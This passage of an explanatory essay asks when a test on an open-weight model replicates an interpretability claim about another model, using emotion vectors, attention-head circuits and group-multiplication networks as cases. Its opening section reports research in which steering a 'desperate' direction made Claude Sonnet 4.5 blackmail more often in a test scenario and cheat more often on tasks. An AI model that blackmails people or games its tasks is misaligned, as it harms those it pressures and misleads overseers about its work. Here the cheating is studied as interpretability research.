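# What counts as replicating an interpretability claim on a different model

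## Interpretability claims and the meaning of replication

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations that neural networks use to turn inputs into outputs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) give the field a practical standard, which is to know enough about a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals. An interpretability claim is a statement about the internal representations or computations by which a model produces a behaviour. As in other sciences, such a claim gains credibility when other people test it, but this is difficult because the people who make the claim often own the only model it describes.

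In April 2026, Anthropic published a claim of this sort about its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model contains "emotion vectors", patterns of internal activity that represent 171 emotion concepts such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". When the researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern, the model blackmailed more often in a test scenario and cheated more often on tasks. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

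Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a closed model, so users can send text in and get text back but can't see what happens in between. With an open-weight model, the developer releases the complete weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the architecture and enough code to run it on any input. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) conclude that outsiders can't do mechanistic research on a closed model. They conclude that such research is only sometimes fully possible on an open-weight model, because some questions also require the training data or training code. So to check the emotion vectors in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) used two small open-weight models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Anthropic had released no code, so they rebuilt the method from its written description.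 Their findings are about Apertus and Gemma, and applying them to Claude requires a further argument.

### What researchers look at inside a model

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in Apertus-8B and 42 in Gemma-4-E4B. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. After "The capital of France is", for example, the residual stream at the last token must end up holding whatever makes "Paris" the likely next word. The numbers a model computes on a particular text are called its activations.

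Each layer has two main parts. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studies a very simple kind of attention head, which attends from each token to the one just before it.

Individual neurons and attention heads mostly do not stand for one concept. As Sharkey and colleagues recount, researchers found that single neurons respond to several kinds of thing at once, and attention heads have the same problem. Much current work therefore looks for features. Definitions differ from paper to paper, but a feature is usually a direction in the space of activations that stands for a concept. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) cites a large body of evidence that language models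 represent concepts as linear directions. The "desperate" vector is one example. To find it, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write stories about desperate characters, averaged the residual stream over those stories, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed the directions along which emotionally neutral text varies most.

Researchers can use such a direction as a probe, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information out of activations, or for steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to change what the model does. The emotion study used its "blissful" vector both ways. As a probe, the vector gave readings on descriptions of 64 activities that correlated (r = 0.71) with how strongly the model preferred each one. Steering with the same vector raised the model's preference rating for the steered activities by 212 points on average, on a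 scale where the activities named in the study range from 583 to 2,465. The probe result alone would not have shown whether the vector influences the model's choices. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, list mistaking correlation for causation as the standard pitfall of probing.

Emotion vectors start from a list of concepts that somebody wrote down. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list. It is a second, auxiliary network that learns to rewrite an activation vector *x* as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

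*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here the *d*'s are the dictionary's directions, *b* is a constant, and nearly all the strengths *f* are zero on any given token. On a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge, the active entries might be one for bridges and one for San Francisco. A person or another model names each entry by looking at the texts that activate it. The dictionary size *n* runs from thousands to tens of millions and affects which concepts get their own entries. A small dictionary may have a single entry for cities, while a large one has an entry for Lisbon. Lan and colleagues add that an entry that seems to stand for a concept can fail to activate on some instances of it, a fault known as absorption.

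A transcoder imitates an MLP by using a sparse dictionary to predict the MLP's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each dictionary entry can write to several later layers, so an entry active on "Dallas" might add "Texas" to the residual stream at many depths. Researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows how the entries active on one prompt influenced each other and the output. The choice of tool can affect the finding. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues give the example of how models add numbers. Other methods had found that models arrange numbers along a helix, while attribution graphs of the same task show lookup-table entries for combinations of inputs.

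A circuit is a set of components and connections that carries out one behaviour. The standard small example is the induction circuit, in which one attention head marks each token with the token before it, and a second head uses those marks to continue a repeated sequence. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and reaches "Mrs" again, the circuit predicts "Dalloway".

To find the parts of a circuit, researchers often use activation patching. They run the model on a clean prompt ("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of") and on a corrupted one ("The Colosseum is in the city of"). Then they repeat the corrupted run with one activation copied over from the clean run, and see how far the answer moves back towards "Paris". Lan and colleagues write the score for a component *k* as

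Δ(*k*) = *F*(corrupted run with *k* patched) − *F*(corrupted run)

where *F* might be the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". A large Δ suggests that *k* contributes to the behaviour. It does not yet establish a circuit, since one must also check that every component is needed, which means that removing any of them makes the circuit match the full model less well. The scores are also touchy. Switching from raw scores to probabilities can reorder the important components, and *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) adds the choice of prompts and the size of the patched piece to the things on which results depend. Two teams can follow the same recipe and still measure somewhat different things.

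### Reproduction, replication and generalization

Psychologists and philosophers of science have argued at length about what counts as a replication, partly because so many replications have failed. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, count six projects that together retested 190 claims from the social and behavioural sciences, and 90 held up. They distinguish replication, which needs new data, from reproducibility, which means getting the same result from the same data with the same analysis. For an interpretability claim, reproduction means rerunning the original analysis on the original model and data. Only Anthropic can do that for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and only for as long as it keeps the model. Similarly, Michaelov and colleagues note that once a company retires a closed model, nobody outside the company can repeat the studies that used it.

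Nosek and Errington define a replication as a study for which every possible result would be "diagnostic evidence" about an earlier claim. A positive result must raise confidence in the claim, and a negative result must lower it. This definition leaves out procedure, whereas most people would say that replicating a study means repeating its procedure and seeing whether the finding recurs. Nosek and Errington think that view is wrong. No study can be repeated exactly, so somebody always has to decide which differences matter, and only a theory of the phenomenon can settle that. For example, if the original study tested Americans in English and the new one will test Tagalog speakers in the Philippines, somebody has to decide whether the materials must stay in English.

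In many studies, researchers would count a success as support for the original finding but explain a failure as a limit on how far the finding reaches. Nosek and Errington call these studies generalizability tests, and include many of psychology's "conceptual replications" (same question, different methods) among them. Every replication also tests generalizability, because its conditions always differ somewhat from the original ones, but not every generalizability test is a replication.

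A result multiplies the odds on a claim by the probability of that result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Take the claim that large models plan their rhymes in advance, and suppose an outside researcher looks for planning in a very small model. Using invented figures, suppose the small model would show planning with probability 10% if the claim is true and 5% if it is false. Finding planning then doubles the odds on the claim, while finding none multiplies them by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, which barely changes them. The experiment may be well worth doing, but it is a generalizability test, and even a string of failures would be only weak evidence against the claim.

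Researchers may learn only long afterwards which group a study belongs to. Otto Loewi won a Nobel Prize for work with frogs showing that nerves signal to the heart by releasing a chemical. Later attempts to repeat the experiment, including his own, failed. The season turned out to be the reason, because Loewi had used winter frogs, and the heart's response to the chemical is far harder to demonstrate in summer frogs. Nosek and Errington use the story to show how studies that everyone considered replications can stop counting as replications once the theory improves. They advise young fields to stay close to the original procedure, because similar methods substitute for the theory that is still missing. Interpretability is a young field in this sense, but outsiders who cannot access the original model's internals cannot follow the advice.

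The philosopher Edouard Machery offers a different account in *What Is a Replication?* (2020). He argues that a replication is an experiment that resamples the components of the original that the experimenters treated as random factors. In statistics, a factor is random when the cases used are a sample from a wider population that the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, and fixed when those cases are the only ones of interest. The 100 topics of Anthropic's emotion stories are plausibly a random factor, because those particular topics don't matter and a new set drawn from the same range should work as well. Machery holds that a replication only assesses whether the original experiment was reliable, and that the idea of a conceptual replication is confused.

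Fletcher, Jones and Rothman, in *Discussion* (2021), argue that Machery's view of the purpose of replication hardly differs from existing accounts and is too restrictive about the generalizations replications can support. Matarese, in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication*, defends the old distinction between direct and conceptual replication and regards Machery's proposal as a misleading change of vocabulary.

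Under both definitions, whether a test on a second model counts as a replication depends on what the original claim was about. Under Machery's, it depends on whether the model was a random factor. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a sample from the population of language models, then Gemma is a new sample from that population, but if Claude was the fixed object of study, a test on Gemma resamples nothing. Under Nosek and Errington's, a test on Gemma is a replication only if a failure there should lower confidence in the claim, which depends on whether the claim was ever about models like Gemma.

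### Which models a claim covers

Some claims concern one model, for example that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a direction for desperation and that strengthening it makes blackmail more likely. Trott calls such research idiographic and defines a single model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, so changing any of these produces a different instance. Failing to find the same result in Gemma therefore cannot refute the claim about Claude, although it might prompt someone at Anthropic to check again.

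Other claims concern a class of models, such as "large language models represent emotion concepts as directions". Trott calls research with this aim nomothetic. A second model from the class is a fair test of such a claim if the class has been defined, but it usually hasn't been. Trott points out that the field has no clear principles for what a representative sample of language models would look like, and that the available models exist because of particular research or commercial interests, so they may not cover the range of possible models. Researchers also haven't settled the question of universality, which is how far different models learn the same circuits.

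Publications often study one model but state their conclusions about the whole class without saying that they are generalizing. Sofroniew and colleagues studied only Claude, and concluded that "large language models form robust, functionally important representations of emotion concepts". They support the broader claim by noting that the vectors behave much the same in Claude before and after the training that turns it into an assistant, which suggests that the vectors come from the earlier stage, when the model learns to predict human writing. If so, the claim should hold for any capable model trained on a lot of human text. Apertus and Gemma might qualify, though both are small. Van der Ben and colleagues' main question was whether the vectors are specific to Claude's training or general to language models.

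The natural test of a claim about a method, such as "Attribution graphs uncover the mechanisms behind a model's answers", is to try the method on other models. Several groups have done so on small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and on GPT-2. Lindsey and colleagues report that the resulting graphs are generally sensible and that the work reproduces many of the original findings, though some components are uninterpretable and some pieces are missing. This is good evidence for the method, but much weaker evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model on which Anthropic first used attribution graphs at length, works in the particular ways Anthropic described.

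### What an outsider has to change

Moving from a closed model to an open one usually forces five changes at once. The first, the change of model, itself combines changes in architecture, size, pretraining and later training. Van der Ben and colleagues could not tell which of these caused the differences they saw, even between their two open models.

The layer changes too. Sofroniew and colleagues took most of their results from a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude. The same relative depth would be layer 21 in Apertus and layer 28 in Gemma, but two models may not do the same work at the same relative depth. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore extracted vectors at nearly every layer. This is thorough, but it also means there are many more layers where the effect could appear by chance.

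When a claim that depends on a dictionary is tested on a different model, the dictionary's size changes, mostly because of the computing resources required. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needs separate output weights for every later layer that an entry writes to, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of layers. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that storing a billion tokens' worth of activations from every layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model would take more than 130 terabytes. Outside researchers therefore use smaller dictionaries, or transcoders that cover one layer at a time.

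The training data for the probe, vector or dictionary also differs. Anthropic derived its emotion vectors from 1,200 stories per emotion, all written by Claude. Van der Ben and colleagues used two collections with nine stories per emotion in each, one written by Apertus and the other by Gemma. They ran both models on both collections to see how much the source of the stories mattered.

The last difficulty is the evaluation prompts. Anthropic took some readings at the punctuation mark just before the assistant's reply, and another model's chat format may have something else there. A small model may also be unable to do the task in which the original behaviour appeared. Unreported settings make replication harder still. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which retests an Anthropic result about rhyme on open models, notes that the original gives no steering strengths or baseline probabilities,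 so anyone repeating it has to reverse-engineer them.

### Four verdicts

A transfer test, which tests a claim on a different model from the one it was made about, can have four outcomes. The examples below use imaginary results for one broadly worded claim, that strengthening the "desperate" direction in language models trained on human text makes them cheat more often on programming tasks.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example on an open model |
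|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The claim's prediction holds on the second model under criteria that match the original ones | Cheating rises, at a comparable steering strength and by the same scoring rule |
| Qualified | The prediction holds only in part, or only under conditions the original did not state | Cheating rises, but only with vectors from one of two story collections |
| Contradicted | The prediction fails on a model the claim covers, in a test that has shown it can detect the effect | Cheating stays flat, although another direction, already known to work, raises it in the same set-up |
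| Undiagnostic | The result would be about equally likely whether the claim were true or false | The model cannot do the programming tasks at all, with or without steering |

If the claim is about Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, no result on Gemma can contradict it. An apparent success on Gemma can also be uninformative. If adding any vector of the same length, even a random one, confuses Gemma enough to make it cheat more, then cheating would rise whether or not Gemma has a direction for desperation.

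## Attention heads: five ways in which two models can share a circuit

The smallest change a transfer test can make is to retrain the same architecture on the same data from a different random seed (the number that fixes the initial weights). Researchers can do this with Pythia, EleutherAI's family of open-weight models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained them all on the same 300 billion tokens and published copies of each model saved at 154 points during training. For the smaller sizes, it also published nine more runs from different seeds. If a claim about a circuit holds in one run but not in another of the same size, differences in architecture or data can't be the reason.

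### Why a head's number cannot transfer

Researchers usually report a circuit as a list of attention heads, such as layer 3, head 1 and layer 4, head 2. In the blog post *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines reviewing a paper that has found two "noun phrase heads" in Pythia-14M, heads 1 and 2 of layer 4. If somebody retrained the model from another seed, there would be no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 to do that job again. The heads in a layer work in parallel and the layer adds up their outputs, so swapping head 1 with head 2, weights included, would not change what the model computes. The layer number does matter, because a head can only use what earlier layers have written to the residual stream.

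A claim about numbered heads is therefore a claim about one trained model. To test it on another, a researcher must first say which property of those heads ought to recur. (Dictionary features raise the same problem, since their order is arbitrary too.) Trott takes his answer from neuroscience, where no two brains match cell by cell, and researchers compare cells by what they do, when they develop, what they connect to and which genes they express. He proposes five "axes of correspondence" for the components of language models. Applied to the previous-token heads that he studies, they give claims like these:

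| Axis | What has to match | Example claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job the component does | Every model has heads that pass on information about the preceding token |
| Developmental | When the component appears in training | These heads appear after about 2 billion tokens in every model |
| Positional | The layer, in absolute or relative terms | These heads sit about halfway through the layers in every model |
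| Relational | The connections to other components | These heads supply induction heads in a later layer |
| Configurational | The geometry of the weights or activations | The weights of these heads occupy the same region of weight space |

The configurational axis is the least explored. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compares heads by the subspaces their weights span, and a claim that two models match on this axis would need that sort of measurement.

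Trott regards functional agreement as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and he considers the objection that it is also enough. He replies that the other axes are not requirements, but that agreement on them raises confidence that the circuits correspond. Disagreement on them is informative when it corresponds to a known difference between the models, such as size. This seems right, provided that the researcher says beforehand which axis the claim is about, because most pairs of models will probably match on at least one of the five.

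### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Trott's own experiment, from September 2025, covers the developmental and positional axes. He took nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), examined each at 16 points in training, and ran them on sentences from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For a sentence of *n* tokens, the score of head *h* is

*R*ₕ = [*A*ₕ(2, 1) + *A*ₕ(3, 2) + … + *A*ₕ(*n*, *n* − 1)] / (*n* − 1)

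where *A*ₕ(*i*, *j*) is the share of its attention that the head directs from token *i* to token *j*. The sum starts at the second token because the first has no predecessor. In a four-token sentence, a head that directs 90%, 60% and 60% of its attention to the preceding token scores 0.7. Trott then followed the highest score in each model over the course of training.

At every size, strong previous-token heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models, with training step as its only input, explained 95% of the variance. Trajectories correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size, and at 0.95 between models of different sizes. The remaining differences went with size, as heads in larger models appeared slightly earlier, strengthened faster and reached a higher peak.

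The fit is an easier test than it sounds. Every model starts with low scores and ends with much higher ones, so any curve that rises at the right point in training will explain most of the variance. EleutherAI also saved no checkpoints between step 512 and step 1,000, when scores were rising. Still, the rise came at roughly the same point in all 36 models, as a developmental claim predicts.

Agreement in position was weaker. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the heads tended to emerge in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, Trott found little consistency beyond some tendency towards the middle layers. The positional results are also less secure, because they changed qualitatively when he replaced the score with the ratio of previous-token attention to the attention a token directs to itself, while the developmental results did not.

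An attention pattern shows where a head reads from, but not what it copies or whether later layers use it, so none of this establishes what the heads do. Trott calls the pattern necessary but not sufficient for the function. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) show how much the two can differ. They looked for heads that help a model settle the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the main run of Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 attended strongly from "lamb" to the word before it. When they changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads attended mainly to "of", which showed that it had been following position more than meaning. Disabling the two heads' attention made the model worse at separating the senses, so the heads contributed to the task without being specialists in it. Pythia-410M had several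 heads that kept attending to the right word despite such changes, yet disabling heads there had only about a thirtieth of the effect.

Rivière and Trott also examined the nine other seeds of Pythia-14M. The timing again agreed, and the strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. But they disabled heads only in the main runs, so the study doesn't show whether the heads in the other seeds serve the same function.

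### Objections to the search for shared circuits

Trott concedes that previous-token heads are simple and that seeds and sizes of one architecture are a narrow class of models. He chose this easy case as a lower bound, since mechanisms that did not generalize here would be unlikely to generalize elsewhere. But success here is only weak evidence about harder cases, and many heads appear to generalize less well than the ones he picked.

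In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models from scratch, using 50 seeds for each two-, four- and eight-layer design and five for the 12-layer GPT-2 small design. For every head in one model, they searched the same layer of another for the head with the most similar attention patterns on 100 prompts, then averaged the similarity over all the other seeds. In one eight-layer design, the average was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Because the method always takes the best match, 0.70 if anything overstates the similarity. The middle layers were generally the least stable, and the dip was deeper in deeper models. Switching the optimizer from Adam to AdamW, which handles weight decay differently, made the heads of the deeper models noticeably more alike across seeds and barely affected performance. How well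 a head transfers can therefore depend on a training choice that most papers about circuits would not mention.

The residual stream differed less between seeds than the attention heads that write to it. Bali and colleagues measured similarity differently for the residual stream and the heads, so the size of the gap is hard to judge. If the finding holds, a claim about what information is present at some layer should transfer better than a claim about which heads put it there.

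One objection to seeking general claims at all is that interpretability is idiographic, meaning that it studies individual cases and need not generalize. Trott answers that the field has had general aims at least since 2020, when Olah and colleagues stated the universality hypothesis. They suggested that if the strongest version were true, researchers could catalogue features in a "periodic table". If it were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

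Another objection is that automated tools will soon find each new model's circuits directly, so nobody will need to extrapolate. Trott replies that people would still need terms to describe how two models agree or differ. A more practical reply is that such tools would not help outsiders with a closed model. Trott accepts the complaint that most developers release neither seeds nor checkpoints, but points out that positional and relational claims don't need checkpoints, and that Pythia and OLMo 2 provide them for the other claims.

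### Induction heads

Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences such as "Mrs Dalloway", are about the best case there is for a universal circuit because, by Trott's count, they agree across models on four of the five axes. They do the same job in models of various sizes, appear at similar points in training, depend on previous-token heads, and tend to sit at similar relative depths. Trott knows of no study of the fifth, the configurational axis.

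The dispute concerns a further claim about what these heads do. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that they are the main mechanism of in-context learning, a model's ability to use what came earlier in the prompt. As evidence, the paper reported that induction heads emerged during training just as in-context learning improved, and that removing them from small attention-only models of one to three layers made in-context learning worse. It measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's prediction error at the 500th token of a text and at the 50th, since a model that uses context well should predict the later token better.

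In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) used "in-context learning" in its more common sense of learning a task from a few examples. They gave 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families (70 million to 7 billion parameters) ten worked examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and a new case to complete. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples illustrate. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples, inserted each head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered.

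In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap. But the scores were correlated, and in most models function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Earlier experiments that removed induction heads had therefore also weakened some of the function-vector mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt separated the two by removing induction heads while sparing the best function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, this hurt accuracy about as little as removing heads at random. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the best induction heads still hurt accuracy seriously. On the 2022 measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters.

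The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt picked them for their causal effect on few-shot tasks but picked induction heads for an attention pattern, though they used separate tasks for choosing and testing heads. Even allowing for this bias, the verdict on the 2022 claim is "qualified". Induction heads recur across models and support in-context learning in the sense that Olsson and colleagues measured, but in larger models they contribute little of their own to learning from examples. Yin and Steinhardt count this as evidence against strong universality, since the two kinds of head had similar effects in their smallest model. A developmental match would not have revealed the difference either, because many function-vector heads begin as induction heads at around step 1,000 and change roles only later in training.

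Failing to find induction heads in a model does not always show that they are absent. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) finds no measurable induction circuit in Pythia-160M, but Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads emerge in all seven Pythia models they followed through training, including one of that size. On Venkatesh's test sequences, Pythia-160M predicted the repeated token far worse than chance. Removing heads could not destroy an ability the model had not shown, so the test cannot establish whether the model has induction heads.

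### The circuit for indirect objects

Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model, performs this task, called indirect object identification. Their circuit became the standard example in the field. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) move this information to the end of the prompt, where it keeps the name-mover heads from attending to "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) also lists negative name movers, which push the correct name down. Each type of head depends on what another type supplies, so the description of the circuit is a relational claim as well as a functional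 one.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick reported in 2023 that the circuit reappears in a larger GPT-2 model and that the model reuses most of it for a different task, naming the colour of an object. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied it in Pythia. They first identified the circuit in the fully trained Pythia-160M, then measured each link by path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one component passes to another without changing the first component's other connections. A link's score is the harm from disrupting it divided by the harm from disrupting everything that could feed the same target.

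The scores generally stayed above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, across models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and from the moment the circuit formed until the end of training. But individual heads changed roles. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover at about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, and other heads took over. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the algorithm persists while its parts change, which concerns the functional and relational axes.

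Their circuits differ from the original in places. Heads that suppress repeated words hurt performance in GPT-2 small but help it in Pythia, and Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit. It is also unclear how low a score must fall before the algorithm counts as a different one. A link that scores 50% leaves half the effect to other components, which might form a second route to the answer.

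He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, asked how many heads carry the answer. They used activation patching to replace the activations of a few heads at the last token with those from a prompt that has a different answer, then checked whether the model switched to that answer. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if the model switched more than 90% of the time. They tested ten runs of Pythia-160M that differed only in their seed and were all 91% to 99% accurate. One head was enough in two runs, two heads in four, and three heads in three. In the remaining run, the smallest sufficient set they found had five heads.

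Such counts can exaggerate small differences, since a pair of heads that works 91% of the time passes and one that works 89% of the time fails. Sampling error adds to the problem. In tests on GPT-2 models, when a claim was false by half a percentage point, estimates from 100 prompts still supported it 38% of the time. But neither the threshold nor sampling error of that size can explain the gap between two Pythia runs, where the best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one and 23.6% in the other. This gap is compatible with the findings of Tigges and colleagues, whose criteria allow one head or five to fill the same role. Whether the ten runs share a circuit depends on whether the claim includes how the heads divide the work.

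A harder test leaves the Pythia family. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and with OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on any token. Xu chose heads by their attention patterns, replaced their outputs with averages, and recorded the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B (90% before) | OLMo 1B (88% before) | OLMoE (59% before) |
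|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Each model has heads with the right attention patterns, but the type of head that matters most differs between models. Xu concludes that only the method for finding circuits transfers, not the circuit itself. If we compare circuits by function, this would contradict the claim that models of this size share the GPT-2 circuit.

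Removing name movers can understate their role because other heads can compensate, and GPT-2 small is known to have such backups. In Pythia 1B, removing the name movers alone improved accuracy slightly, but removing them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 53 points and left the model preferring the wrong name. Accuracy can also hide effects. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads left accuracy intact but reduced the correct name's raw-score lead over the wrong name from 3.95 to 0.95.

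More seriously, Xu left out GPT-2 small, the model in which the circuit was discovered, because it chose the right name over the wrong one on only 57% of Xu's prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80% for the same model, and He and colleagues measured at least 98.9%, so something in Xu's prompts or scoring must differ from theirs. Leaving out GPT-2 small also meant that Xu never tried the recipe on the one model whose circuit was already known, so some of the apparent differences between models may come from the test.

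In Venkatesh's comparison of Pythia with Qwen2.5, the Pythia models lost 80% of their performance on the task after two to five heads were removed, and the Qwen models after one. Venkatesh attributes this to grouped-query attention, a design in which several heads share keys and values, but acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. But in the two larger Qwen models, the critical head is in the first layer, and removing a head from that layer also destroys recall of facts. This looks more like general damage than a circuit for either task. Xu found that removing five random first-layer heads from OLMo cut accuracy on a different task by 57 points on average. Venkatesh's control removed a random head from a middle layer, so it could not have revealed general damage from removing first-layer heads.

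Even within one model, the circuit found can depend on the prompts used. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits on forms of the task other than the one used to find them. In one comparison, a circuit found on sentences that mention the recipient first scored 0.87 on such sentences and 0.54 when the order of the names was reversed. The circuit found on the reversed order scored above 0.9 on both. Two teams that chose different word orders could therefore report different circuits for the same model.

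## Group multiplication: two explanations of the same small networks

When two teams disagree about a circuit, the cause may be a difference in their models or in their analyses. One dispute about very small networks comes close to isolating the effect of the analysis. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) explained how such networks learn to multiply the elements of a finite group. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the same set-up and described a different algorithm. Each team trained its own networks, so the second study was a replication and not a reproduction, but both teams used the same architecture, the same task and many random seeds. They differed mainly in what they looked for inside the networks.

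### The task, and the six symmetries of a triangle

A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. For example, an equilateral triangle has six symmetries, which are the ways to pick it up and put it back into its own outline. Let *r* be a turn by 120° and *s* the flip that leaves corner 1 in place. All six symmetries are combinations of *r* and *s*. Let *xy* mean "do *y*, then *x*". The order matters, because *rs* swaps corners 1 and 2 while *sr* swaps corners 1 and 3.

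| Symmetry | Where corners 1, 2, 3 go | Corners left in place | Trace of its 2×2 matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* (do nothing) | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 2 |
| *r* | 2, 3, 1 | 0 | −1 |
| *r*² | 3, 1, 2 | 0 | −1 |
| *s* | 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 0 |
| *rs* | 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0 |
| *r*²*s* | 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The group that both teams studied most is S5, the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network receives two elements *x* and *y* and must pick their product out of 120 candidates. There are 14,400 possible pairs. The network trains on 40% of them, memorizes those, and only much later starts to get the other pairs right, a delay known as grokking. It has one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and its score for a candidate answer *z* is

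score(*z*) = Σᵢ outᵢ(*z*) × ReLU[leftᵢ(*x*) + rightᵢ(*y*)]

where *i* runs over the neurons and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Each neuron therefore amounts to three lists of 120 numbers, and an explanation has to say what is in the lists and why they produce the right answer.

### Matrices and traces

A representation assigns a matrix ρ(*x*) to every element *x* so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. For the triangle group, the obvious choice is the 2×2 matrices that rotate and reflect the plane. The group also has a one-dimensional "sign" representation, which assigns 1 to the rotations and −1 to the flips, and a trivial one, which assigns 1 to everything. These three are irreducible, which means they don't split into smaller representations, and every other representation of the group is built from them. S5 has seven irreducible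 representations.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks look up ρ(*x*) and ρ(*y*), multiply them to get ρ(*xy*), and score each candidate *z* by the trace of ρ(*xy*)ρ(*z*⁻¹), where *z*⁻¹ undoes *z*. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and in a representation it is largest for the identity matrix. The right answer scores highest because it makes the product the identity matrix. For *x* = *r* and *y* = *s*, the candidate *rs* scores 2, the other two flips score −1, and the three rotations score 0. An earlier explanation of networks that add numbers modulo 113, which relied on sines and cosines, is a special case of this account.

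Chughtai and colleagues drew their evidence mostly from one S5 network. Its output scores correlated at 0.77 with the traces of a four-dimensional representation called "standard", at 0.51 with those of the sign representation, and at zero with those of the rest. The first two sets of traces together explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and replacing the scores with an approximation built from them reduced the network's test loss by 70%. The left and right lists consisted almost entirely of combinations of entries from the matrices of the same two representations. A linear map also recovered the matrices ρ(*xy*) from the hidden neurons almost without error. Deleting the directions that carried the standard representation's matrices raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with 4.79 for guessing evenly among the 120 answers.

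They then ran summary checks on seven groups, with four seeds each of this architecture and of a one-layer transformer, and found the same kind of structure in all of them. Which representations a network learned, and how many, varied from seed to seed. They concluded that weak universality holds, meaning that networks draw their circuits from a shared family, but that strong universality, in which they all learn the same circuits from that family, does not.

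The deletions show that the network needs information equivalent to ρ(*xy*), but not that it gets this information by multiplying matrices. In the neurons that use the standard representation, ρ(*xy*) explained only 11% of the variance, against 77% for ρ(*x*) and ρ(*y*) together. Chughtai and colleagues traced the multiplication neuron by neuron only for the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number, and admitted that the multiplication is hard to interpret in general. In an appendix, they mentioned that the embeddings, plotted in two dimensions, formed clusters that matched the cosets of a subgroup, but they weren't sure this meant anything.

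### Cosets

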